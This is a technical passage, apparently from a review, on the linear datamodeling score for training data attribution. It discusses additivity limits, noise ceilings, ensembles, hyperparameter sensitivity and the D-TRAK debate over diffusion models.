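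One half remains the sensible default for a general comparison of methods, and a second fraction such as 0.75 or 0.9 would show whether their ranking holds. Someone interested in a particular deletion should also test removing groups of that kind and size. For a question about one existing model whose training is smooth enough, the closest match is Ilyas and Engstrom's protocol, which fixes the randomness and removes 1% of the data.

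## What additivity assumes and what it misses

The LDS adds up the attribution scores of the examples in a subset, which assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else the subset contains. Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods make the same assumption. Datamodels and Shapley values are additive by construction. Users of influence functions usually estimate the effect of a group by summing the leave-one-out effects of its members, and TracIn is implicitly additive too. Predictions made by summing a fixed list of scores are additive even if the method uses gradients, curvature or dozens of trained models to compute those scores.

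### What a perfect score requires

The outputs don't have to equal the sums. Since the LDS compares ranks, a method scores 1 on a query if the output is a strictly increasing function h of the sum for every subset in the evaluation:

f(q, S) = h( Σ τᵢ(q) ), summed over all i in S

Suppose that as helpful examples accumulate, the probability of the correct class rises steeply and then levels off near 1. The hundredth helpful example adds less probability than the tenth, so the effects are not additive. Summed attribution scores can still rank every subset correctly, because more helpful data always means a higher probability.

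Even this weaker condition is restrictive. If two subsets both contain example a but not example b, replacing a with b changes both sums by the same amount, so the condition requires both outputs to move in the same direction. If the replacement raises one output and lowers the other, no list of scores can rank all the subsets correctly.

Additivity is a restriction only when subsets leave out more than one example. If each subset leaves out a single example, the leave-one-out effects rank the outputs perfectly.

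### A case where every additive score fails

An additive model can fail completely with only four training examples. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of examples 1 and 2 is in the subset, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the output for all six pairs, along with the sum of each pair's scores, using the scores 4, 1, 0 and −2 from the worked example at the start.

| Examples in the subset | Output | Sum of scores | Rank of sum |
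|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 4 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 3, 4 | 0 | −2 | 6 |

The two subsets with output 0 have ranks 1 and 6, which average 3.5. The four subsets with output 1 also have an average rank of 3.5, so the correlation is 0.

Other scores do no better. Each pair has a complement, made of the other two examples, and the two sums always add up to the same total. If one is the highest sum, the other is the lowest, and so on, so their ranks average 3.5. Here a pair and its complement also have the same output, so the average rank for each output value is 3.5 and the correlation is zero. The exception is a method that gives all four examples the same score, which makes all the sums equal and leaves the correlation undefined. The same argument applies to a training set of any size at α = 0.5, if every subset has the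 same output as its complement.

This pattern can arise when a query needs two facts. In an example from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, training examples 1 and 2 both teach the first fact, and examples 3 and 4 both teach the second. A pair succeeds only if it covers both facts, which gives the same six outputs. All four examples are useful, and by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 1/4. Every pair therefore sums to 1/2, so the LDS is undefined even though the Shapley values are correct. A predictor that applied the two-fact rule directly would rank the pairs perfectly.

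Duplicates are a milder case. Suppose examples 1 and 2 are copies of the same photograph, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. Among the six pairs, only {3, 4} has an output of 0. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 correctly rank {3, 4} last, but they also rank {1, 2} above the four pairs with a single copy, although all five have the same output. The correlation is 0.77, and no other scores give a higher one.

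### Separating the additive part from the rest

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out how much of an output additive scores can capture. In their setting, each training example enters the subset independently with probability α. As before, let xᵢ be 1 if example i is present and 0 if it isn't. They rescale this indicator to have mean 0 and variance 1:

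φᵢ = (xᵢ − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For a group A of examples, φ_A is the product of the φᵢ of its members. Any expected output F, however complicated, is then exactly a weighted sum of such products:

F(S) = Σ c_A φ_A(S), summed over all groups A

The coefficient of the empty group is the average output. Coefficients of single examples describe additive effects, and those of larger groups describe interactions. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to compute. The products are uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of F is the sum of c_A² over all non-empty groups.

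The best linear datamodel follows directly. It keeps the average and the single-example terms and drops everything else:

- The weight of example i is cᵢ/√(α(1 − α)), which equals the average effect of adding example i to a random subset.
- The mean squared error is the sum of c_A² over all groups with two or more members.

The difference of means described earlier therefore estimates exactly the weights of the best linear datamodel. Saunshi and colleagues also show that the ℓ1 penalty moves each example's coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero.

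For the duplicate photograph at α = 0.5, the coefficients are 1/4 for each copy and −1/4 for the pair. The variance is 3/16, and the pair's interaction contributes 1/16 to it, so additive scores cannot capture a third of the variance. If the output is instead 1 only when exactly one of examples 1 and 2 is present, both single coefficients are 0 and the pair's coefficient is −1/2, so all of the variance comes from the interaction.

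Saunshi and colleagues include each example independently, so their subsets vary in size. With 50,000 examples and α = 0.5, the standard deviation of the sizes is about 112. This variation makes the average effect of an example part of the variance, where it counts as additive signal. In an LDS evaluation, that effect drops out because all subsets have the same size. The non-additive share of the variance can therefore be larger in an LDS evaluation, even for the same training procedure.

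### Removing a whole group

The same coefficients give the effect of deleting a group I. Averaged over random subsets, the output falls by

α Σ θᵢ − Σ (−1)^|A| (α/(1 − α))^(|A|/2) c_A

where θᵢ is the linear datamodel's weight for example i. The first sum covers the members of I, and the second covers all groups A inside I with at least two members. The factor α appears because a random subset contains only a share α of the group to begin with. For the two copies of the photograph at α = 0.5, the first part is 0.5 and the interaction adds 0.25. Deleting both copies lowers the output by 0.75 on average, and additive scores predict only two thirds of that.

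The error can be much larger for large groups because the factor in front of c_A grows exponentially with the size of A when α is above one half. In an example from Saunshi and colleagues, a model classifies a query correctly only if more than 50 of 100 related images are in its training set, and α is 0.9. A typical subset then contains about 90 of the images, so adding or removing one almost never changes the result. The individual effects of 60 images add up to about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, yet deleting all 60 makes the model misclassify the query every time.

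The LDS can miss errors of this kind. At α = 0.5, a random subset nearly always contains between 40 and 60 of any 100 similar images, and most curves look straight over such a narrow range. For example, if the output is 1 − e^(−3x), where x is the share of the 100 images present, only about 1% of its variance is non-additive. Equal positive scores for the 100 images would get a perfect LDS, because the output always rises with the number present. But deleting all 100 lowers the output by 0.77 on average, while the best linear datamodel predicts a fall of only 0.34.

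Saunshi and colleagues note that the exponential errors didn't appear in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues (2022), where the effect of deleting images grew at most in proportion to the number deleted. They suggest that this is partly due to the choice of output. If the probability of the correct class is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the number of related images, its log-odds are exactly linear in that number, so the interaction terms in the formula vanish.

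### Measuring the non-additive part

Fitting a linear datamodel and testing it on new subsets would show how much additive scores miss, but the fit needs a great many retrained models. Saunshi and colleagues avoid it by comparing models trained on overlapping subsets:

1. Draw a random subset S, then make a partly redrawn copy S′. Each example keeps its status (present or absent) with probability ρ. Otherwise, draw its status again.
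2. Train a model on each of the two subsets and multiply their outputs.
3. Average this product over many such pairs of subsets. Call the result H(ρ).
4. Repeat for ρ = 0, for a small value such as 0.1, for twice that value, and for ρ = 1.

An interaction among k examples carries over from S to S′ only if all k keep their status, which has probability ρᵏ. Writing W_k for the sum of c_A² over all groups of size k, this gives

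H(ρ) = W₀ + W₁ρ + W₂ρ² + …

A quadratic curve through the values of H at the three smallest values of ρ estimates W₀ and W₁. At ρ = 1, H is the sum of all the W_k, so subtracting W₀ and W₁ leaves the non-additive part. For the duplicate photograph, H is 0.5625 at ρ = 0, about 0.576 at 0.1, 0.59 at 0.2 and 0.75 at 1. The curve gives W₀ = 0.5625 and W₁ = 0.125, and the remainder is 0.0625, or 1/16, as before.

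The number of trained models needed for an error of at most ε grows as 1/ε³ and doesn't depend on n, the size of the training set. A regression may need a number of models proportional to n/ε². The two models in each pair should be trained with different seeds, even at ρ = 1, where their subsets are identical. Otherwise, training noise would count as part of the signal.

Saunshi and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,000 test examples. The output was the margin, which compares on a logarithmic scale the probabilities of the correct class and the most likely incorrect class. For almost half of the examples, the estimated non-additive part was below 10% of the total. The linear fit was best for examples that the models classified confidently, whether correctly or not, and worst for those near the decision boundary.

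These percentages understate how much of the variance is non-additive, because the total includes W₀, the squared average output. If an output has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and half of that variance is non-additive, the reported figure is 0.5/26, or about 2%. Including W₀ may also partly explain the poor results near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero and W₀ adds little to the total.

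*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* directly reports the non-additive share of the variance in model output, for a small arithmetic task with eight groups of training data and all 256 possible subsets of those groups. For the hardest problems, this share reached about 66% during training and was about 22% at the end. The output was the fraction of answers that were exactly correct, which is more prone to threshold effects than log-odds are.

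### The ceiling with noise and interactions together

Let B be the non-additive share of the signal variance σ_F². Attribution sums can correlate only with the additive part of the expected output, so their correlation with F is at most √(1 − B). Training noise reduces this further by the factor derived earlier. The highest Pearson correlation that additive scores can reach is therefore

√(1 − B) / √(1 + λ/R)

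For B = 0.2, λ = 3.43 (the CIFAR-10 value) and five seeds per subset, the ceiling is 0.894/1.298 = 0.69. The table gives ceilings for other values of B, calculated from the noise-to-signal ratios that Vary and colleagues measured.

| Non-additive share B | No training noise | CIFAR-10, R = 5 | CIFAR-10, R = 20 | GPT-2, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
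| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Using more seeds or applying the noise correction can raise the ceiling to the value in the second column, but no further. For GPT-2 with five seeds, even a B of 0.2 would lower the ceiling more than the noise does.

The formula can also show how much of a low score non-additivity does not explain. TRAK's score on CIFAR-10 is roughly 0.35 after correction for noise. If interactions alone caused the shortfall, B would have to be about 0.88. On the same dataset, MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 without training noise implies that B is at most about 0.08. This bound holds for fixed seeds and for subsets that leave out only 1% of the data, so it doesn't determine B at α = 0.5.

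The ceiling applies only to the Pearson correlation. B measures how far the output departs from a sum, but an LDS of 1 requires only that the output be an increasing function of a sum. An output that levels off as the sum grows can therefore have a sizeable B and still allow an LDS of 1.

### Choosing the model output

Park and colleagues warn that an output far from linear in the training examples limits every additive method, which is why they prefer log-odds to the loss. If f is the log-odds of the correct class, the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). Raising f from 0 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.57, while raising it from 4 to 6 lowers it by 0.016. Even if examples had additive effects on the log-odds, each example's effect on the loss would still depend on the other examples in the subset.

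This argument is weaker for a rank-based metric. With one seed per subset, ranking the subsets by loss reverses their ranking by log-odds, so apart from the sign, the choice between these two outputs can change the LDS only through the attribution scores.

For a method that uses the gradient of the output at a single trained model, choosing the loss instead of the log-odds often doesn't change the LDS, apart from the sign. The gradient of the loss for a query is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct class, and that factor is the same for every training example. The choice does matter when a method averages over several models or checkpoints, because with the loss a model with p = 0.5 gets 50 times as much weight as one with p = 0.99. It also matters for datamodels, where least squares gives different weights for differently curved outputs,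 and for TRAK, whose linear approximation Park and colleagues expect to work badly for the loss.

Averaging the outputs over seeds makes the difference between log-odds and loss affect the evaluation itself again. Suppose two runs on subset A give log-odds of 0 and 6, while both runs on subset B give 2. A has the higher average log-odds, 3 against 2, but B has the lower average loss, 0.13 against 0.35, because A's run at 0 raises its average loss much more than its run at 6 lowers it.

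For language models, the two outputs can rank models differently even with one seed, because each is a sum over many tokens (words or pieces of words). Park and colleagues add up the log-odds of the correct tokens, whereas Vary and colleagues use the negative loss. For example, on a text with two tokens, a model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 has total log-odds of 4.6, compared with 2.8 for a model that gives both 0.8. But the second model has the lower total loss, 0.45 against 0.70. Scores for the two outputs therefore measure slightly different things, and an evaluator should state which output was used.

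### Predictors that include interactions

The strongest challenge to additivity comes from methods that predict joint effects directly. The tensor network datamodels of October 2026 divide the training data into d groups and treat the outcomes for all 2ᵈ subsets of groups as a table, most of which is unknown. They fill in the table from a limited number of retrained models by assuming that it has a simple structure. In one version, the prediction is a sum of R products, each with one factor per group. A factor takes one value when its group is present and another when it is absent. This version needs only 2dR numbers, yet a single product can represent a rule such as "all five of these groups are necessary".

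*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* tested linear and tensor network datamodels on a task where a small transformer has to chain several additions, such as +4, +7 and +3. Different groups of training data teach different additions, with more than one group for each addition. With 24 groups and 1,024 observed subsets, a linear datamodel left 67% of the variance in new outcomes unexplained, while the best tensor network left 7%.

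The paper also compared direct predictions with the LDS, which it computed by adding up the Shapley values of each fitted datamodel. On a twelve-group version of the task, one tensor network's direct predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.164 with the retrained outcomes, but its LDS was 0.031. On an eight-group version, the figures were 0.697 and 0.358.

The twelve-group result comes from only two seeds, and both numbers are low. The evaluation used all 220 subsets of three groups, but for any one chain of additions, only eight of these subsets teach all three steps. If the other 212 outcomes differed only by chance, a predictor that identified the eight successful subsets perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.32. Ideal additive scores, equal for the six relevant groups and zero for the rest, would reach about 0.11. Interactions are therefore essential in this task, but an LDS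 of 0.031 also reflects an imperfect fit. The linear datamodel did no better, at 0.032.

The advantage was smaller on a less artificial task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on subsets of ten groups of documents about sports and music. A linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes, one tensor network explained 67%, and the average of several tensor networks explained 73%. On other tasks, simpler nonlinear predictors sometimes did better than tensor networks.

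Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add interactions without retraining any models. Ordinary influence functions estimate how removing each example would shift the model's parameters, add up the shifts for a group, and multiply the total shift δ by the slope of the output. Heo and colleagues add a term for the curvature C of the output:

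change in output ≈ slope · δ + ½ δᵀCδ

The second term breaks down into one contribution for each pair of examples. When the output is a loss, a pair's contribution is positive if both examples shift the model in similar ways, as near-duplicates do. In this term, examples with similar inputs generally count as redundant if they have the same label and complementary if their labels differ.

They compared the predictions with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9. The new estimate had the highest Spearman correlation in every case and improved on ordinary influence functions by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues rightly don't call this an LDS result, because their predictions are not sums of individual scores. They also deliberately built groups of similar examples, where additive estimates are known to fail.

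The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary LDS evaluation, where the output is measured on a single query, because Heo and colleagues predicted the average loss over a test set. For a single query in binary logistic regression, both terms of their formula depend only on the predicted shift in that query's log-odds, which is a sum over the removed examples. As long as the slope term dominates, the correction changes the size of the predictions but not their ranking. If the output is the log-odds, the curvature is zero and the correction disappears.

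### The case for keeping the sum

Defenders of the LDS can reply that it tests attribution scores the way people use them. Most methods produce one number per example, and users add these numbers up. If the sums predict badly because of interactions, users' conclusions about groups of examples will be wrong too, so a low LDS is informative.

Linear datamodels also predict well in practice. Ilyas and colleagues found that the outputs of image classifiers trained on random subsets were close to a sparse sum of the effects of individual training images. In the removal experiment described earlier, they used the weights to choose which images to remove, which shows that additive weights can also be useful when subsets aren't random.

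The tensor network experiments don't contradict this, because they include or exclude whole groups at once. In the addition task, each required step has 372 training examples. A random half of the individual examples would contain about 186 of them, and the chance of missing all 372 is about 2⁻³⁷², so the sudden failure that makes the task non-additive would practically never occur in a standard LDS evaluation. Modelling interactions between individual examples is also much harder, since 50,000 images form 1.25 billion pairs.

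The reply is weaker for someone who plans to withdraw an entire source, such as every document from one publisher. That person needs to know what happens when all the similar examples are removed together, and random halves provide almost no evidence about that. A better test would retrain on random combinations of whole sources. It could also include nonlinear methods, because the evaluator would only have to replace the sum g(q, S) in the calculation with each method's direct prediction for the subset.

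## What a higher score shows about a method

Researchers mostly use the LDS to decide which attribution method is better. The cleanest comparison scores all methods on one retraining bank, with the same subsets, queries and training noise. For any single query, the noise then multiplies every method's Pearson correlation by the same factor, 1/√(1 + λ/R), so it doesn't change their order. But published scores are averages over queries, and the factor differs between queries, so the noise can change which method has the higher average.

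### How noise can reverse a comparison

An invented example has two methods and two queries. Training noise doesn't affect the first query (λ = 0) but strongly affects the second (λ = 8). With one seed per subset, the factor is 1 for the first query and 1/√9 = 1/3 for the second.

| Query | λ | Method A, true | Method A, observed | Method B, true | Method B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
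| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Method B is better on average, but method A gets the higher score because the noise hides two thirds of B's large advantage on query 2 and none of A's smaller advantage on query 1. A would still score higher with two seeds per subset, but with three, B would score slightly higher, at 0.385 to A's 0.381.

A reversal like this requires one method's advantage to lie mainly on the noisiest queries. It is a real risk for image classifiers trained from scratch with one or two seeds per subset, but much less likely for GPT-2 with five seeds, where the factor for a typical query is 0.96. Correcting each query's correlation for noise before averaging restores the methods' order if the λ estimates are accurate.

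Since averages hide differences between queries, an evaluator should also report the share of queries on which each method does better.

### Scores from different evaluations

Without a shared bank, a gap between two scores can come from the protocol. A larger subset fraction α weakens the signal, more seeds raise the noise ceiling, and λ can differ between models. The choice of output also matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report different CIFAR-10 scores for the loss and the ELBO.

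Scores may not be comparable even when the datasets have the same name, because the data can differ. "CIFAR-2" means cats and dogs in the TRAK evaluation, but cars and horses in the work on diffusion models by Mlodozeniec and colleagues. If λ is known, a reader can adjust a score for a different number of seeds, but no such formula exists for a different model, output or subset fraction.

### Averaging scores over several models

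Attribution scores contain noise from the training of the network used to compute them and from steps such as random projection. An attribution ensemble averages the scores from several independently trained models, which reduces this noise and raises the LDS.

The mathematics mirrors that of training noise. For one query, let c be the attribution noise-to-signal ratio. This is the variance that the method's randomness adds to the sums across subsets, divided by the variance of the expected sums. Averaging over E models divides the noise variance by E, so the correlation with the expected output is approximately

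correlation with E models = ρ∞ / √(1 + c/E)

where ρ∞ is the correlation that an unlimited ensemble would reach. Vary and colleagues use this relation to forecast the score of a large ensemble from a small one with K models:

forecast for E models = (correlation with K models) × √( (1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E) )

The small ensemble needs at least two models, because c is estimated from the differences between models. For each pair of models, half the variance of the difference between their sums estimates the noise variance. If two models together reach a correlation of 0.25 and c is 3, the forecast for 20 models is 0.25 × √(2.5/1.15), or 0.37.

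Vary and colleagues checked the forecasts against measured scores, after correcting both for training noise. Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK on CIFAR-10 with one network per ensemble member, where the scores were so noisy that a reliable estimate of c took five members. The largest EK-FAC ensemble had 30 models, so the accuracy of forecasts for much larger ones is unknown.

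It makes sense to remove the effect of training noise in the retrained outputs from the LDS, because that noise comes from the test. Noise in the attribution scores is a defect of the method itself, and anyone who plans to compute those scores from a single model will get it, so the single-model LDS is the relevant one for them.

Because c differs between methods, which method scores higher can depend on the size of the ensemble. The next table compares two invented methods. Method X has a ρ∞ of 0.40 and a c of 1, and method Y has a ρ∞ of 0.50 and a c of 8.

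| Models averaged | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.50 |

X is better with up to 11 models, and Y is better with 12 or more. A crossover like this may be why another method overtook SOURCE on CIFAR-10 when Bae and colleagues averaged over ten models.

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of models or, better, the same amount of computation. Comparing methods with equal numbers of ensemble members can mislead, because some methods use more models per member. In the experiments of Vary and colleagues, one member used a single network for EK-FAC, six checkpoints from one training run for SOURCE, and up to 20 networks for TRAK, so ten members of the largest TRAK version took 200 trained networks.

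In early work on reducing this computation, *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried two substitutes for independent models. One reused a trained network many times with different dropout masks, each of which switches off a random part of the network. The other added small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to a network and fine-tuned several sets of them on random halves of the data.

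For small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-2, TRAK scores from five trained networks with dropout masks had a higher LDS than scores from 25 independent networks without masks. For a model that generates piano music, one network with masks had a higher LDS than ten without them. One music network with three sets of adapters roughly matched five independent networks, with 78% less training time and 61% less time to compute the scores. Dropout masks reduce the training needed but not the gradient computations. A variant that uses the masks for only part of TRAK's formula took about half as long as the full version.

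These results come from an LDS with 50 subsets, so small differences between ensembles are uncertain. The masked copies share one training run, so averaging them does not remove error from that run. The forecasting formula assumes independent members, so its forecasts for these copies would probably be too optimistic.

Whether an ensemble is desirable also depends on the question. Two networks trained with different seeds may really depend on different training examples, so averaging over other networks may remove the model-specific differences that someone investigating one deployed model wants to know about.

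### Tuning a method to the score

Many attribution methods have settings that their developers choose by trial. TRAK, for example, can apply soft thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. A sum over 25,000 images contains thousands of small, noisy scores, so removing them can make the sum more accurate. Choosing the threshold that gives the highest LDS may therefore raise the LDS a good deal. But the order of the remaining scores doesn't change, so a user who reads only the top 20 training examples gets the same list.

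In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much such settings affect the LDS. They tested TRAK, TracIn, three versions of influence functions and LoGra, which compresses gradients. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits and CIFAR-2 images, and modelling WikiText-2 with GPT-2. For each task they varied one or two settings at a time and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models.

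Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. For one version of influence functions, raising the regularisation from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. This regularisation is a constant added to the diagonal of the curvature matrix before inverting it, so that directions with almost no curvature don't dominate the scores. The best settings also differed between tasks. Scores computed from a network after five passes through the data were best on MNIST but did poorly on CIFAR-2.

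Park and colleagues had found that compressing TRAK's gradients less could lower the LDS, even though it should preserve more information. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to insufficient regularisation, which matters more when the compressed gradients have more dimensions. When they tuned the regularisation, larger dimensions gave a higher LDS. An evaluator who tested only the default regularisation of zero would have drawn the wrong conclusion about TRAK.

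A threefold difference within one method is larger than many published differences between methods. If researchers tune their own method but run its competitors with default settings, the comparison partly measures how much tuning each one received, so every method should get a similar search over settings.

The search should also use different subsets and queries from the final evaluation. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.015 too high on average. Errors on a shared retraining bank are not independent, so the real excess is usually smaller. But it grows with the number of settings tried, and public banks make it easy to try hundreds.

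Users who have no retraining bank can't tune by LDS at all. For them, Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose the regularisation constant r without retraining. Let g be the gradient of the query's output, and let F be the average over training examples of each loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each candidate r, compute t_k = gᵀ(F + rI)^(−k)Fg for k = 1, 2 and 3.
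2. Compute ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃) and average it over a set of test examples.
3. Choose the r for which this average is closest to 0.5.

ξ approaches 1 when r is much larger than every eigenvalue of F, and is lower at smaller values of r. The theory gives a condition under which a larger r would still raise the LDS, and ξ is the part of that condition that can be computed without retraining. The target of 0.5 is empirical, and targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

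In six combinations of data, model and gradient compression, the chosen value of r generally did much better than r = 0 and was often close to the best one, for both influence functions and TRAK. A rule based on a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues did not work consistently. The procedure selects only r, so the training checkpoint and the amount of compression still have to be chosen by other criteria.

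### Errors in individual scores

Errors in scale do not affect the LDS, but errors that differ between examples do. TRAK's approximations cause both kinds. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that these errors can make TRAK's exact ranking of training examples differ considerably from the ranking by true leave-one-out effects, but that TRAK can still separate strong influences from weak ones.

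The analysis follows TRAK's three approximations and compares two extreme cases. The query is one of the training examples in the related case and is independent of all of them in the unrelated case.

- Replacing the network with a linear function of its parameters causes an error about as large as the effect itself. This holds in both cases, so effects in the related case remain much larger.
- Using the formula for leaving out one example, instead of solving the linearised problem again, adds an error that becomes negligible as the dataset grows.
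- Projecting the gradients from d dimensions to k shrinks the scores by a factor of about k/d in the related case, but only √(k/d) in the unrelated case. A strong projection can therefore erase the difference between them.

Tong and colleagues illustrated the last point with a simulation that had 200 parameters. They compared the 5th percentile of scores in the related case with the 95th percentile in the unrelated case. For the true effects, the related score was 1.66 times as large as the unrelated one. This ratio fell to 1.42 when the projection kept three quarters of the dimensions, 0.89 with a quarter, and 0.42 with a tenth. When the ratio is below 1, some unrelated examples score higher than some related ones.

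At α = 0.5, the LDS also depends on thousands of moderate and small scores. A method could reliably identify the few strongest examples and still have a modest LDS because it ranks the others badly. This may be true of TRAK, which would help explain why it did well in removal experiments despite an LDS of only 0.271 on CIFAR-10.

The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, but neural networks usually have more. The projection result in particular may not hold for them. Zheng and colleagues kept 32,768 dimensions for a diffusion model with 35.7 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the parameter count, and still obtained some of the highest scores in their evaluation. However, an experiment by Tong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 showed the same qualitative pattern of errors.

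### The dispute over diffusion models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues raised the LDS for diffusion models with design choices that they called theoretically unjustified. The training loss of a diffusion model is the average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖², where ε is the noise in an image and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. The natural way to attribute this loss with TRAK is to use its gradient. Their variant, D-TRAK, instead uses the gradient of ‖ε̂‖², the squared size of the estimate, which omits ε.

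The table gives the LDS for generated images, with attribution scores computed from one trained model at 100 noise levels. For both methods, the output measured on the retrained models was the ordinary loss. ArtBench-5 contains paintings in five styles.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.159 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 0.195 | 0.239 |

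So scores derived from the wrong function predicted the loss better than scores derived from the loss itself. Both gradients multiply the slope of ε̂ by a factor, which is proportional to ε̂ − ε for the loss and to ε̂ for D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues also tried mixtures of the form ηε̂ − (1 − η)ε, with η between 0 and 1. The LDS was lowest at η = 0.5, which corresponds to the loss, and rose towards both ends, even though the factor at η = 0 contains only the random noise.

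On one view, D-TRAK is a success even though theorists have yet to explain its results, because attribution is meant to predict what retraining would do, and D-TRAK's predictions were better. It also did better on a test that doesn't use the LDS. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 images from the same random starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median CLIP similarity between the old and new images was 0.881 with D-TRAK's choices and 0.943 with TRAK's, so D-TRAK had found images that mattered more. D-TRAK also did better on ArtBench-2 and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces.

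A more sceptical view is that a method can score well by estimating something other than the effect it is meant to estimate. If the size of ε̂ and the loss respond to similar training images, a stable estimate of the effect on the size of ε̂ can predict changes in the loss better than a noisy estimate of the effect on the loss. Suppose an exact but noisy method has a ρ∞ of 1 and a c of 8. Its correlation from one model is 0.33. A method that estimates a related quantity, with a ρ∞ of 0.7 and a c of 1, reaches 0.49. The second method does predict better here, but its higher score doesn't show that it estimates what its formula suggests, and its predictions could fail in settings where the two quantities respond to different training images.

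Noise seems to explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-2 test images, D-TRAK's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.10 when the number of noise levels rose from 10 to 1,000. The choice of checkpoint also matters, since D-TRAK did best with the final model and TRAK with an earlier one. On ArtBench-2, TRAK's LDS was comparable to D-TRAK's when TRAK used its best checkpoint and 1,000 noise levels, although Zheng and colleagues consider that much computation unrealistic. But D-TRAK also beat TRAK ensembles, so variation between trained models can't be the whole explanation.

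Later work offered two theoretical explanations for D-TRAK's gain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point to the curvature matrix, which TRAK and D-TRAK build from the gradients of individual training losses, an approximation known as the empirical Fisher. Changing the loss function therefore changes the matrix as well as the gradients. They recommend another approximation, which treats only the network's output as linear in the parameters and keeps the squared loss unchanged. The noise ε doesn't appear in that matrix, so setting ε to zero would not change it. D-TRAK's gain could then come partly from compensating for a poor curvature estimate. Their method, which follows the theory more closely, outperformed the earlier ones both on the LDS and in tests that removed the top-ranked images. This weakens the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues that methods built on theoretical assumptions may do worse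 in practice.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, instead argue that the loss is the wrong output to attribute. It measures how far a model's predictions are from the data. Two models can be equally far from the data in different directions, in which case the change in loss is near zero although the models behave differently. They propose measuring the distance between the predictions of the two models directly:

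effect of removing example i = average of ‖ε̂(full data) − ε̂(without i)‖²

On this account, D-TRAK works because dropping ε removes the comparison with the data. D-TRAK still reduces a whole image of predicted noise to one number, which loses information about where the predictions changed. Lin and colleagues report a higher LDS for their own method than for D-TRAK.

That result doesn't fit easily with their argument. If the retrained output in the LDS is the diffusion loss, then a method scores well by predicting the quantity they reject. Like the Wasserstein distance, a squared distance can't show whether a training image raises or lowers the loss. To test the new definition directly, an evaluator would have to record the retrained models' full noise predictions and check whether the method predicts how much those predictions change.

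Running both gradients with both curvature matrices on one retraining bank, with equal tuning, would distinguish the two explanations. If the curvature matrix is the main problem, D-TRAK's substitution should stop helping once the matrix is computed as Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend, but it should still help if the main problem is the loss.
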